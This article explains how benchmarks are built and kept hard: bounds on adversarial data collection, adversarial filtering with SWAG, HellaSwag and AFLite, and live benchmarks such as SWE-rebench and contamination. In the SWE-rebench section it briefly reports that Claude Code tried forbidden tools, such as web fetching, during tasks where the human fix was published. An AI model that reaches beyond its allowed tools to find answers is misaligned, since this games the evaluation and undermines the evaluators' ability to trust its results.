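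- The first and second can share errors on at most 10% × 20% = 2% of questions.
- The first and third can share errors on at most 10% × 30% = 3%.
- The second and third can share errors on at most 20% × 30% = 6%.

The sum is 11%, or 11ε² in general. Shirali and colleagues prove this bound, but at ε = 0.1 it is no use, since the first classifier alone guarantees an error of at most 10%. However, the sum counts some errors twice. If the second classifier gets 20% of the original questions wrong, that accounts for all the error it is permitted, so it must correctly answer every question the first one got wrong. Allowing for this lowers the bound to 6ε², or 6%, so three rounds do guarantee some progress. The gain is much larger when ε is small, because the bound depends on its square. At ε = 0.01, even the looser formula gives 0.11%, about a ninth of the 1% that one classifier guarantees.

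The guarantee applies to the vote, and the newest classifier alone has a much weaker one. After *t* rounds of collection, the starting data make up only 1/(*t* + 1) of the mixture, so the newest classifier could get a share (*t* + 1)ε of ordinary questions wrong. Developers usually release a single new model rather than a vote among all their old ones. This is one way training on adversarial questions could make a model worse at ordinary ones, as Kaushik and colleagues found.

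### How the rounds stall

Shirali and colleagues also prove that more rounds may never bring the error below ε²/8, however the organisers weight the batches or the votes. They prove this with an example in which progress stops. For ε = 0.1, the example can consist of 800 equally common questions.

Each of the first 20 classifiers gets 20 questions wrong. One of these questions is the same every time, and the other 19 are different for each classifier. Every classifier stays within its 10% error allowance, because it gets 2.5% of the original population wrong and 5% of each earlier batch of errors, where it misses only the shared question. Since that question is always just one of 20 in a batch, it never carries enough weight to force the developers to fix it.

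After 20 rounds, the classifiers can also start forgetting. The mixture now has 21 equal parts, the starting data and 20 batches of errors, so each part has less than 5% of the weight. The next classifier can get the first one's whole batch of errors wrong, plus the stubborn question in each of the other 19 batches, and its total error on the mixture is still only about 9.4%. Later classifiers can keep cycling through old mistakes in the same way. Since they all get the stubborn question wrong, no weighting of their votes will correct it.

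The organisers in this example keep all the old data, which is enough to prevent trouble in some other training loops. *Context Collapse* (2026) analyses models that train on data generated by earlier versions of themselves. In a simple form of regression, the error grows without limit if each new dataset replaces the last, but keeping all the earlier data prevents this. In the dynamic benchmark, the old errors stay in the collection, but each batch's share of the weight keeps shrinking.

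This kind of forgetting occurs in practice. *SyncLoop* (2025) describes a system that trains a model on mathematics problems and makes them harder each round. The second-round model got more of the first round's problems completely wrong, and fewer fully right, than its predecessor.

However, the stall in the 800-question example is very mild. The vote gets 799 questions right, an accuracy of 99.875%, and many real answer keys have a higher error rate than that. Shirali and colleagues conclude that there is no provable benefit beyond three rounds, which is true of how the error shrinks as ε becomes very small. But at ε = 0.1, the 6% error that three rounds guarantee is far above the floor of 0.125%. The error could fall from 6% to 1% between the fourth round and the twentieth without contradicting any of the theorems.

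For the same reason, the floor probably doesn't explain why Wallace and colleagues' models levelled off at about 84% accuracy. An error of nearly 16% is far above the minimum the theorem implies, unless ε is very large. Limited training data or the limits of RoBERTa are more likely causes.

### Getting below the floor

Shirali and colleagues found that a two-level design reduces the guaranteed error from order ε² to order ε³. The organisers run three rounds as before and treat the resulting vote as a single classifier. They add the errors of that vote to the mixture, run three more rounds, and then do the same again. The final answer is the majority of the three votes, which combine nine classifiers in total.

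| Bound on the error | Formula | ε = 10% | ε = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One level: guaranteed after three rounds | 11ε² | 11% | 0.11% |
| One level: floor for any number of rounds | ε²/8 | 0.125% | 0.00125% |
| Two levels: guaranteed after nine classifiers | 543ε³ | 54.3% | 0.054% |
| Two levels: floor | ε³/2 | 0.05% | 0.00005% |

The large constant makes the two-level guarantee useless at ε = 10%. The guarantee is stronger than the one for three ordinary rounds only when ε is below about 2%, and falls below the one-level floor only when ε is below about 0.023%. The theorem therefore proves that the two-level design is better in principle, but not that it would help at the error rates of most benchmarks. The design also makes the collection harder to organise, because the nine classifiers have to be built one after another.

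An appendix to the same paper describes a procedure whose error has no floor. It is based on boosting, an established technique that combines many weak classifiers and gives more weight to questions the combination gets wrong. In the 800-question example, the stubborn question would hold about a third of all the weight after two misses. The third classifier would then have to get it right to stay within its 10% error allowance. After *t* rounds the error is at most exp(−(1 − 2ε)²*t*/2). At ε = 0.1, this limit is about 4% after 10 rounds and 0.17% after 20.

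People can't easily carry this out. The organisers would have to calculate a weight for every question in the population and then draw questions in proportion to those weights. A worker trying to think of a sentence that fools a model can't do either of these things.

### Questions with no settled answer

So far, every question has had a correct label that the writers know. Shirali and colleagues also considered the case where a share δ of the population of questions has random labels, for example because people can't agree on them. A classifier can't predict a random label, so with two possible labels it gets about half of these questions wrong.

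Suppose that 10% of the questions have random labels and that ε is 1%. The first classifier gets half of the random questions wrong, which is 5% of all questions. Its errors on sound questions add at most another 1%, so random questions make up at least five sixths of its errors. When the organisers mix these errors half and half with the original data, the share of random questions rises from 10% to at least about 47% in a single round.

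The general theorem applies when δ is larger than ε. For a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε, random questions make up at least some fixed share of the collected data. The guaranteed share gets smaller in later rounds because later classifiers may also get more of the sound questions wrong.

This is a more practical worry than the floor of ε²/8, because it takes effect in the first round and, like wrong answers in a key, gets worse as models improve. But the theorem leaves out verification, which is meant to remove such questions. Wallace and colleagues' checkers kept 70% of the ordinary hypotheses but only 63% of the adversarial ones written against the retrained model. How well verification continues to work depends on the checkers.

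### Simulated rounds

The stalling example proves only that some sequence of classifiers can make the process stall, and ordinary training might never produce such a sequence. Shirali and colleagues tested this by simulating the process on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on 50,000 items from SNLI.

The researchers first trained a small neural network on each dataset and kept only the items it labelled correctly, so that a network of the same design could in principle get everything right. In each round, they then trained a new network, gave more weight to the items it got wrong and took a majority vote of all the networks so far. They repeated the whole process 100 times for CIFAR-10 and 50 times for SNLI.

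On both datasets, the average error of the vote levelled off above zero. Runs that ended badly tended to show the problem the theory describes early on. The researchers measured how often the majority vote also made the mistakes that early networks shared, as with the stubborn question. On CIFAR-10, this measure after four rounds had a correlation of 0.46 with the vote's error after 25 rounds. On SNLI, the correlation was 0.68 for the measure after six rounds. The vote's own error at those early points predicted almost nothing about its final error.

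This is decent evidence that the mechanism occurs outside the constructed example. It is weaker evidence about real benchmarks, because the software only changed the weights of items in a fixed dataset, and nobody wrote new questions. The networks were also tiny, with 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, and the first ones got only 73% and 68% of their training items right. Some of the remaining error may reflect how hard such small networks are to train.

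### How far the theory applies

Two assumptions make the theory more pessimistic than real life. First, it keeps ε fixed, while developers keep building better models. Nie and colleagues, for example, switched from BERT to RoBERTa after their first round. Halving ε cuts the floor to a quarter. Second, the theory keeps the population of questions fixed, while real organisers can add new kinds of text or move to harder tasks. A third assumption, that writers find every error a classifier makes, is optimistic. Real writers find only some, so a real benchmark may not achieve even what the theorems guarantee.

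Later theory places the problem within performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they later learn from. For example, a popular traffic forecast changes traffic when drivers avoid the roads predicted to be busy. In *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe dynamic benchmarks as a deliberate use of such a feedback loop. One of the field's main results is that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. Specifically, the data's sensitivity to the model must be below γ/β, where γ is the least curvature of the function that training minimises and β limits how quickly its slope can change. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) still gives a weak response as the standard requirement.

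Adversarial collection probably doesn't meet that condition. The writers look for whatever the current model gets wrong, so even a small change to the model can produce a very different set of questions. A stable model also may not be the best one. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) describes a simple regression problem in which retraining finds the best model if the model's release shifts only the average of the data, but settles on a worse one if the release also changes the data's spread.

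*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) studies how much fresh data a training loop needs, using simulations in which models trained repeatedly on a mixture of genuine and model-generated data. The error kept falling towards zero when the genuine share stayed fixed and each batch was larger than the last. When the genuine share shrank quickly, the error stopped falling before it reached zero, although it could still end up lower than at the start. Shirali and colleagues' model already assumes unlimited data in every round, so larger batches would not remove its lower limit on error. But both results suggest that organisers should not let the original data shrink to a negligible part of the mixture.

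The theorems are also about how good the trained models become, not how well a benchmark ranks them. Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. Scores change a lot from one dataset to another, but while ImageNet dominated the field, the order of the models stayed much the same. Researchers built a deliberately messy imitation called ImageNot, trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking. A benchmark whose rounds no longer improve models could therefore still show which model is better.

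Random labels would also harm the ranking. If 47% of the questions have random labels, a five-point difference between two models on the other questions shrinks to less than three points on the whole test. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's research group reports that collecting just one label per question is best for benchmarking when annotators are unreliable. That advice presumably doesn't apply to collections of a model's failures, which need the extra checks.

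## Filtering out the questions that models find easy

In adversarial filtering, software does most of the work of finding hard questions, so it is cheaper than having people write questions against a live model. SWAG, the dataset that introduced the method, cost about 20 cents per question, compared with about a dollar for Adversarial NLI.

### Swapping out easy endings

SWAG tests whether a model can tell what is likely to happen next in an everyday scene. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built it from video and film captions. Each question gives one caption and the beginning of the next, and the model picks one of four endings. In one question, a woman takes a seat at a piano on a stage. In the right ending, which comes from the real caption, she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys." In one wrong ending, she "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll."

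People who write wrong answers tend to leave accidental clues, as Gururangan and colleagues had found in SNLI, so SWAG used machine-generated wrong answers instead.

1. A small language model wrote 1,023 different endings for each question, and the team provisionally assigned nine of them as wrong answers.
2. The team split the questions at random, trained a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from generated ones, and tried it on the other 20%.
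3. A wrong answer counted as easy if the classifier rated it below the real ending. The software replaced two easy answers per question with endings from the stock of 1,023 that the classifier had rated higher.
4. The team made a new random split, trained a new classifier and did the same again, until the accuracy stopped falling.

The classifier's accuracy dropped from about 60% to close to chance. It relied mostly on style, such as how long an ending was, which words it used and how predictable they were.

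A generated ending may fool a classifier because it is a good ending, so people had to check the results. A worker saw the real ending alongside five generated ones, rated each as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best two. The team discarded the gibberish and any generated ending that the worker liked best. The check was badly needed because workers rated a third of the generated endings as likely. On the finished dataset of 113,000 questions, five workers voting together scored 88% and the best model scored 59%.

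### Answers without the question

BERT soon scored 86.7% on SWAG. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found that it had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text. When BERT was trained and tested on the four endings alone, without the context, it still scored 74.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. When the words within each ending were also shuffled, it scored 60.4%, more than the previous year's best model had scored with the full question.

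A better filter would not have made SWAG hard for BERT. When the team reran the filtering with BERT itself as the classifier, BERT's accuracy on endings from the old language model never fell below about 75%. Nearly all of those endings had machine-like features that BERT could detect, so swapping one for another didn't help. With endings from OpenAI's first GPT model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

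HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the endings and BERT to filter them. It also added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. On WikiHow, filtering lowered BERT's accuracy to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three, because a longer ending gives GPT more chances to make a detectable mistake. Zellers and colleagues settled on two sentences, which people still found easy. The endings for video captions were much shorter, and after filtering people got only 60% right. Workers had to remove realistic generated endings over several rounds before people reached 94%, and BERT's score rose too.

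The result was 70,000 questions on which people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large, the best model, 47.3%.

### A forecast of 100,000 years

Zellers and colleagues also estimated how much computing a model would need to reach human level. They plotted the accuracy of existing models against the computing used to train them, then extended the fitted line. They estimated that it would take a billion hours, or over 100,000 years, on a fast graphics card of the time, unless methods or hardware improved.

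The official leaderboard of Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) records what happened instead.

| Date | Model | Accuracy on the test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2019 | BERT-Large | 47.3% |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | 85.2% |
| March 2020 | ALUM | 85.6% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 base model, with ten solved examples | 95.3% |
| | People | 95.6% |

RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT trained longer and on more data, closed nearly four fifths of the gap in about two months. This didn't strictly refute the forecast, which assumed no improvements, but the forecast was a very poor guide to how long the benchmark would stay hard.

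No model had beaten the human score on this leaderboard when it closed to new entries in November 2024. On the validation set, which most researchers used, a model did. *Task Compass* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 96.1% for a model with 567 million parameters trained on HellaSwag and 13 related datasets, compared with 95.7% for people. The exact date when a model passed the human score doesn't mean much, because the human figures come from a sample of 400 questions. Their standard error is about one percentage point, which is larger than the gap between the model and human scores on either set.

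The team had planned at this point to build another dataset in the same format, using the best generator and filter available. They noted that this would work only if the generator kept making mistakes that people could spot. As generators improve, more of their "wrong" endings are in fact good ones, as had already happened with the short video captions. A strong model from 2026, asked to continue a caption, would mostly write endings that deserve to be marked correct.

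Newer models also pick up clues that BERT missed. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, tested ten models on HellaSwag with and without the question text. On average, removing the text left 68% of their predictions unchanged. All ten models chose the right ending for about 18% of the questions without the text, whereas ten independent guessers would almost never all choose it. The researchers also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash inspect all 10,042 validation questions. It flagged 85.1% for wrong endings that are implausible in any context, such as one that recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. Filtering with BERT in 2019 had not removed these endings.

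### AFLite

The SWAG procedure works only on questions for which a machine can generate hundreds of wrong answers. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simpler algorithm, AFLite, which deletes whole questions and therefore works on most labelled datasets.

1. Train the adversary model on a small sample of the questions and set that sample aside. Use the model to convert every other question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
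2. Choose a random subset of the questions, train a simple classifier to predict the answers from the embeddings, and have it predict the answers to the rest. Do this many times with different subsets.
3. Compute each question's predictability score, the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all predictions for that question.
4. Delete the questions with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, provided that they reach a threshold.
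5. Repeat with the remaining questions until too few reach the threshold.

Here is a small example with six hypotheses about the premise "A man is playing a guitar on a stage." Suppose the embedding is a single number that happens to measure how negative a sentence sounds, although real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The third hypothesis is mislabeled.

| Hypothesis | Recorded label | Embedding | Score, pass 1 | Score, pass 2 |
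| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A man is making music. | Entailment | 1 | 100% | deleted |
| A person is on a stage. | Entailment | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| There is no musician on the stage. | Entailment (wrong) | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| The man is asleep in bed. | Contradiction | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody is playing an instrument. | Contradiction | 9 | 100% | 50% |
| The man has never touched a guitar. | Contradiction | 10 | 100% | deleted |

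The classifier averages the embeddings for each label and gives a new sentence the label with the closer average. In the first pass, it trains on two sentences per label and predicts the other two. If it trains on the four middle rows, the averages are 5 for entailment and 6 for contradiction. It then correctly labels the sentence at 1 as entailment and the one at 10 as contradiction. Across the nine possible splits, each sentence gets three predictions.

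Four sentences score 100%. Suppose the threshold is 75%, each pass may delete two sentences, and the algorithm breaks the tie by deleting one from each label. In the second pass, the classifier trains on one sentence per label and no sentence scores above 50%, so the algorithm stops. Each label now has one negative-sounding sentence and one positive-sounding sentence, so AFLite has made the clue useless, as it was designed to. However, the share of wrong labels has risen from one in six to one in four. In the first pass, the classifiers correctly called "There is no musician on the stage" a contradiction every time, but the sentence was mislabeled, so the algorithm counted their answers as wrong and kept it.

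*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) defines the goal more exactly. It measures how predictable a set of questions is by the average accuracy of classifiers that train on a random part of the set and predict the rest. The ideal filter would find the subset of at least *n* questions with the lowest average. The number of subsets doubles with each added question, so nobody can check them all for a real dataset. AFLite instead removes the most predictable questions a batch at a time.

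### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues first used AFLite on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", a reader has to decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer. Experts had written 273 such problems for an older test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, and models were already scoring around 90% on a variant of it.

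The team had online workers write 77,000 questions, of which 53,000 passed a check by three other workers. They used 6,000 to prepare RoBERTa as the adversary and ran AFLite on the remaining 47,000. In each pass, 64 classifiers trained on 10,000 questions each, and the algorithm deleted up to 500 questions with scores of at least 75%. It kept 12,282 questions in the end. Many of the deleted questions shared a pattern in emotional tone that is hard to see in any single question. For example, a weak person climbs the beginners' walls while a strong one climbs the advanced ones, so a reader can match the negative word with the negative role.

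People scored 94.0% on the filtered test, and RoBERTa scored 79.1%. Models have since caught up on this test too. HyperAI's *Common Sense Reasoning On Winogrande*, a table of published results, lists ST-MoE at 96.1% after training on the task. The answer options alone still seem to give no clue to the answer. Chizhov and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, scored 49.8% on WinoGrande when it saw only the two options, no better than guessing. On HellaSwag, the same model scored 64.6% without the question.

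WinoGrande's workers earned 40 cents for a pair of questions and 3 cents for each check, or roughly $1.80 in pay for every question that survived the filter. SWAG cost much less because its filter discarded mostly machine-written text.

### What the filter removes

Filtered benchmarks are harder, but that alone doesn't show they are better. Le Bras and colleagues argue that AFLite removes clues that had inflated scores. They filtered SNLI with RoBERTa as the adversary, then trained and tested models on what was left.

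| | Full SNLI | Filtered SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, seeing only the hypothesis | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The middle row directly supports their argument, because a model that sees only the hypothesis can rely only on clues. Training on filtered data also helped on HANS, the outside test for models that rely on matching words. RoBERTa did better on all three parts of HANS when trained on a third of SNLI, chosen by a milder run of the filter, than when trained on all of it. On one part it scored 46.3% instead of 28.2%. Results on two other collections of test items were mostly about the same with either training set.

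The filter also worked on photographs. On ImageNet, it tended to remove images of standard poses and keep unusual ones, such as a butterfly's cocoon, and the best model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 63.5%.

People's errors on SNLI nearly doubled, from 11.9% to 22.2%, as the bottom row of the table shows. Le Bras and colleagues concede that the filter may also delete questions that are easy for legitimate reasons. Questions on which people disagree are another likely cause of the increase. In a test on artificial data, unlike in the example with the guitarist, AFLite removed most of the points with wrong labels, probably because the planted clue agreed with those labels.

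### Choosing the adversary

Filtering questions by one model's errors puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose that models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 50 that both get wrong. If the organisers keep only the questions that A got wrong, A scores zero on the new test and B scores 50%, although they did equally well on the original questions.

AFLite is less extreme because it uses simple classifiers on a model's embeddings rather than the model's own answers. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined how much the choice of adversary matters. The researchers filtered four datasets with 18 different adversary models, then tested all 18 models on every filtered set. The datasets were MultiNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. The researchers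 filtered only the test questions and trained the models on ordinary data.

Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly every model. Most models scored 80–90% on the full MultiNLI test, but after filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

On MultiNLI and SNLI, the models' rankings changed greatly depending on which adversary filtered the questions. On the two common-sense tests, stronger models still tended to score higher, though the exact order varied. Some of this variation is noise. If 1,000 questions are left and two models both have a true accuracy of 40%, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2.2 points. With 18 models between 35% and 45%, many places in the ranking would depend on luck, which still makes the test less useful for comparing models.

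Models that shared a pretrained base with the adversary typically ranked several places lower on the filtered test than on the unfiltered one, and none ranked higher. Noise cannot explain this penalty. A developer whose model served as the filter would unfairly look worse than its competitors.

Filtering also left a higher share of questions that people disagreed on. Five workers had labelled each test item in MultiNLI and SNLI, and at least three had to agree. As the adversary got stronger, average agreement fell on the questions that survived, while agreement on the questions deleted in the first pass stayed high. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contested items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest collecting more labels for these items and asking models to predict how people's answers divide, because a single correct answer makes little sense for such items.

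The team also ran smaller tests on questions that people had written against a model. They trained models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on Adversarial NLI. On the second and third rounds, which were written against RoBERTa, most models scored about the same as guessing, the largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below guessing. Results on AdversarialQA were broadly similar, with stronger adversaries producing harder questions for all the models. But only two of the models tested, BERT and RoBERTa, had served as adversaries in these collections, so this is weaker evidence of unfairness than the filtering experiments.

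Phang and colleagues recommend testing many models and never judging a dataset's difficulty by the score of the model used to filter it. Filtering with several different models at once might spread the penalty more evenly across models, but it would take more computation and would not help with the contested questions, which every filtering model over-selected.

### The size of the pool

Filtering raises the share of hard questions in a pool but doesn't add any. If a model answers 98% of the pool correctly, the organisers need 50,000 questions to find 1,000 that it fails. At 99.5%, they need 200,000, and some of the failures will be errors in the answer key. SWAG had a related limit, because none of its generator's endings could bring BERT's accuracy below 75%. To make a harder test, the organisers have to improve the pool by using a better generator or more knowledgeable question writers.

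Benchmarks that use filtering now start with better pools of questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of expert-written questions, tested submissions on leading models before the expensive human review, so reviewers spent no time on questions that the models could already answer.

Models can also screen for faulty questions. Chizhov and colleagues turned their audit of HellaSwag into a software package, BenCheck, which tests whether models need the question text to answer, looks for grammatical errors and compares the lengths of right and wrong answers. When they used Gemini to annotate HellaSwag, it flagged 8.0% of questions for having more than one correct ending and 1.1% for marking the wrong ending as best. Deleting every faulty question would leave little of HellaSwag's video half, so the remaining questions would mostly test how well a model can complete how-to articles. The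 researchers therefore recommend BenCheck mainly for auditing benchmarks and advise caution in using it to repair them.

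## Replacing questions on a schedule

Filtering can make a benchmark hard at release, but it can't keep the questions out of later training data. Live benchmarks regularly replace their questions because a model can't have memorised a question from training data that ended before the question first appeared.

### What a date can show

Suppose a website publishes new programming problems every month, and two models attempt the problems from January through June. The scores in this example are made up.

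| Model | Training data ends | Problems from January–March | Problems from April–June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | End of March | 80% | 60% |
| B | End of the previous December | 62% | 60% |

Model A scores 20 points lower on problems from after its training data ends. Model B had seen neither the earlier nor the later problems, and its score dropped by only two points. The later problems may therefore be slightly harder, but about 18 points of A's drop probably come from having seen the earlier ones. The two models do equally well on the later problems, which were new to both. Few published comparisons of old and new questions include a model like B, so they usually can't separate the effects of memory and difficulty as clearly.

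The method also depends on knowing when a model's training data ends. Developers don't always state this date, and they may add newer text in later stages of training. PELCRA's *LLMLagBench* estimates the date by testing models on more than 1,700 questions about news events from January 2021 to October 2025. The point at which a model stops answering correctly suggests when its data ends.

### From source to retirement

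A live benchmark needs a supply of new questions that somebody else produces anyway, since writing them all from scratch every month would be expensive. *MathArena* (2025) uses mathematics competitions. Its pipeline, with the last step that every live benchmark needs, works like this:

1. A competition publishes its new paper, which gives every problem a date.
2. The maintainers extract the problems and the official answers.
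3. They run each model on the problems several times. Software then finds the final answer in each response and checks it against the official one.
4. They publish the scores. From this point on, the problems may enter anyone's training data.
5. When newer models have had a chance to train on the problems, the maintainers replace them with those from a later competition.

In its first year, the project tested over 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions held in 2025. The results supported the suspicion that contamination had inflated scores on older mathematics benchmarks. But each competition supplies only about 23 problems on average, so if a model is right 90% of the time, its score on a single competition has a standard error of over six percentage points. On all 162 problems, the standard error is still about 2.4 points.

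*LiveBench* (2024) tests mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. Some of its questions come from recent competitions, scientific papers and datasets, and others are harder versions of questions from older benchmarks. Software scores all the answers against recorded correct answers, so the results don't depend on another model's judgement.

According to *LiveBench*, the maintainers add and update questions every month. How much this helps depends on which questions they retire. Suppose they replaced one-sixth of the set each month. If they always retired the oldest questions, the whole set would be new after six months. If they chose at random, about a third of the original questions would remain, since (5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.33. Even if they retired the oldest questions first, a model whose training data ended three months before the test could have seen half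 of the questions.

Epoch AI describes LiveBench's updates as periodic releases, each with its own fixed set of tasks. The maintainers designed a revised release in early 2026 to stop developers from tuning their models to the public questions. The news site Aigazine reports that Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.2 points, with GPT-5.1 Codex Max and Gemini 3 Pro within a point of it. When LiveBench came out in 2024, the top models scored below 70%. Models improved a lot in between, so the top score would surely have risen much more on the original questions. LiveBench probably lasted because its maintainers kept adding harder kinds of task, which is separate from keeping the questions fresh.

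These changes make scores from different releases hard to compare. AnotherWrapper's *LiveBench leaderboard* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 80.7% and Claude Fable 5 at 78.3% in August 2026, but it puts o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, in first place with 84.6%. Apparently, the site pooled scores from several releases and o3-mini was tested on an easier one.

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) keeps its old problems and lets readers choose which dates to count. It collects problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces, and records when each appeared. Models have to write programs, repair their own faulty code, work out what a program will do and predict the output of tests. Early scores by date exposed contamination. A DeepSeek coding model released shortly after August 2023 did much worse on LeetCode problems published after that month. The paper also reports signs that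 developers had tuned some models to HumanEval, an older programming benchmark.

The date cut stops working if nobody adds new problems. The newest problems in version 6 of LiveCodeBench are from April 2025, but LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench v6* still uses that version to rank models released in 2026. Most of those models could have trained on every problem in it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 ranks first among the 45 models listed, although stronger models exist. This suggests that the leading American developers have largely stopped reporting this score.

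### Repairing newly reported faults

Software repair shows the difference between old and new questions most clearly, because researchers have run both kinds of test on many of the same models. OpenAI released the fixed set, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an archived leaderboard, ranks Claude Opus 5 first, with 97%, or 485 of the 500 tasks. But OpenAI had found flawed tests or descriptions in about 82 tasks, so Opus 5 must have passed roughly 67 or more of these. It may have guessed from the surrounding code what the flawed tests required, or it may have remembered the original fixes.

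SWE-rebench, run by the cloud-computing company Nebius, replaces these tasks with newer ones from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. When someone reports a fault there and a programmer fixes it, the report and the fix form a dated task with a known solution. An automated pipeline collects these pairs and packages each with a working copy of the project. The model reads the report and edits the code, and it succeeds only if the project's tests then pass. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a setup in which every model uses the same simple agent program and prompts, so that a better agent program isn't mistaken for a better model.

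The maintainers have kept up the supply fairly well. They reported results monthly from August 2025 to February 2026, usually on around 50 tasks. In May 2026, they added 110 tasks from March, April and part of May and switched to larger, less frequent batches, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*. The May batch was larger because it covered more time, and it still averaged only about 44 tasks a month. By June, the collection had 860 tasks (Andriushchenko, 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*).

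Scores on the new tasks were much lower than on the old ones. DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified but only 21.3% of *SWE-rebench*. That drop alone could mean the new tasks were harder, so comparing two models is more informative. Aigazine reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 scored almost the same on SWE-bench Verified, 80.8% and 80.2%. On SWE-rebench's tasks from January 2026, they scored 51.7% and 39.6%. Harder tasks would lower both scores, but they don't easily explain why MiniMax's fell by 11 points more. MiniMax may have relied more on leaked answers or on training aimed at the old benchmark. The old test may also have been too easy to show a difference in skill.

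The same models scored far higher a month later. The table compares their January scores, from AI-Radar, with their February scores, from the project's own leaderboard, SWE-rebench (2026).

| System | 48 tasks from January | 57 tasks from February | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, using Opus 4.6 | 52.9% | 58.4% | +5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
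| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |

The 14-point rise in a month didn't mean that the models had improved by that much, because the maintainers had changed the method along with the tasks. They removed the limit of 80 steps per task and the worked demonstrations in the prompt, and for some tasks they told the model the names of functions that the tests would call. Claude Code, a complete agent that doesn't use SWE-rebench's agent program, gained only 5.5 points. This suggests that most of the other systems' gains came from the changes to the prompt and step limit rather than from easier tasks, but that is a guess from one system on about 50 tasks.

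The leaderboard gives Opus 4.6's February score an error of ±0.66 points, which evidently covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. With 57 tasks, chance variation in which faults people reported that month adds a standard error of about six points. The top eight models were within five points of each other, so their order could well change with another month's tasks.

The leaderboard also flags any model tested on tasks that are older than the model's release. This rule is stricter than one based on the training cut-off, and developers can't get around it by keeping the cut-off secret. For example, it applies to GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, on the February tasks.

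An agent can still look up the published fix during the test, whatever the task's date. In November 2025, Claude Code tried to use forbidden tools, such as one that fetches web pages, in one or two of 47 tasks. The maintainers have since turned off its web search. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that came after the bug report, because that part contains the human fix.

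Microsoft's similar project, SWE-bench-Live, was updated less regularly. It opened in May 2025 with 1,319 tasks, and SWE-bench-Live (2025) reports 1,565 a month later. On the project's code page, *SWE-bench-Live*, the maintainers then promised 50 new tasks a month. But they also froze the two subsets meant for leaderboard comparisons, to keep the comparisons fair and cheap to run, so newer models are more likely to have trained on the answers, as with any fixed benchmark. In December 2025, the maintainers posted results for Claude 4.5 with a warning that its training data, which ran to July, might have included the answers. In 2026 they added tasks in other programming languages and for Windows.

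Users also reported that some tasks stopped working over time. The maintainers now advise testers to run the correct solution three times before each evaluation and drop any task where it fails. Old software tasks therefore need upkeep even if they haven't leaked.

### Near-duplicates and the effect of exposure

A question can be newer than a model's training data and still closely resemble something in it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates of test questions. These are training examples that use different words but pose the same task as a test question or supply the idea needed to solve it. For instance, MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. Olmo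 3's training data contains a different program that does the same thing.

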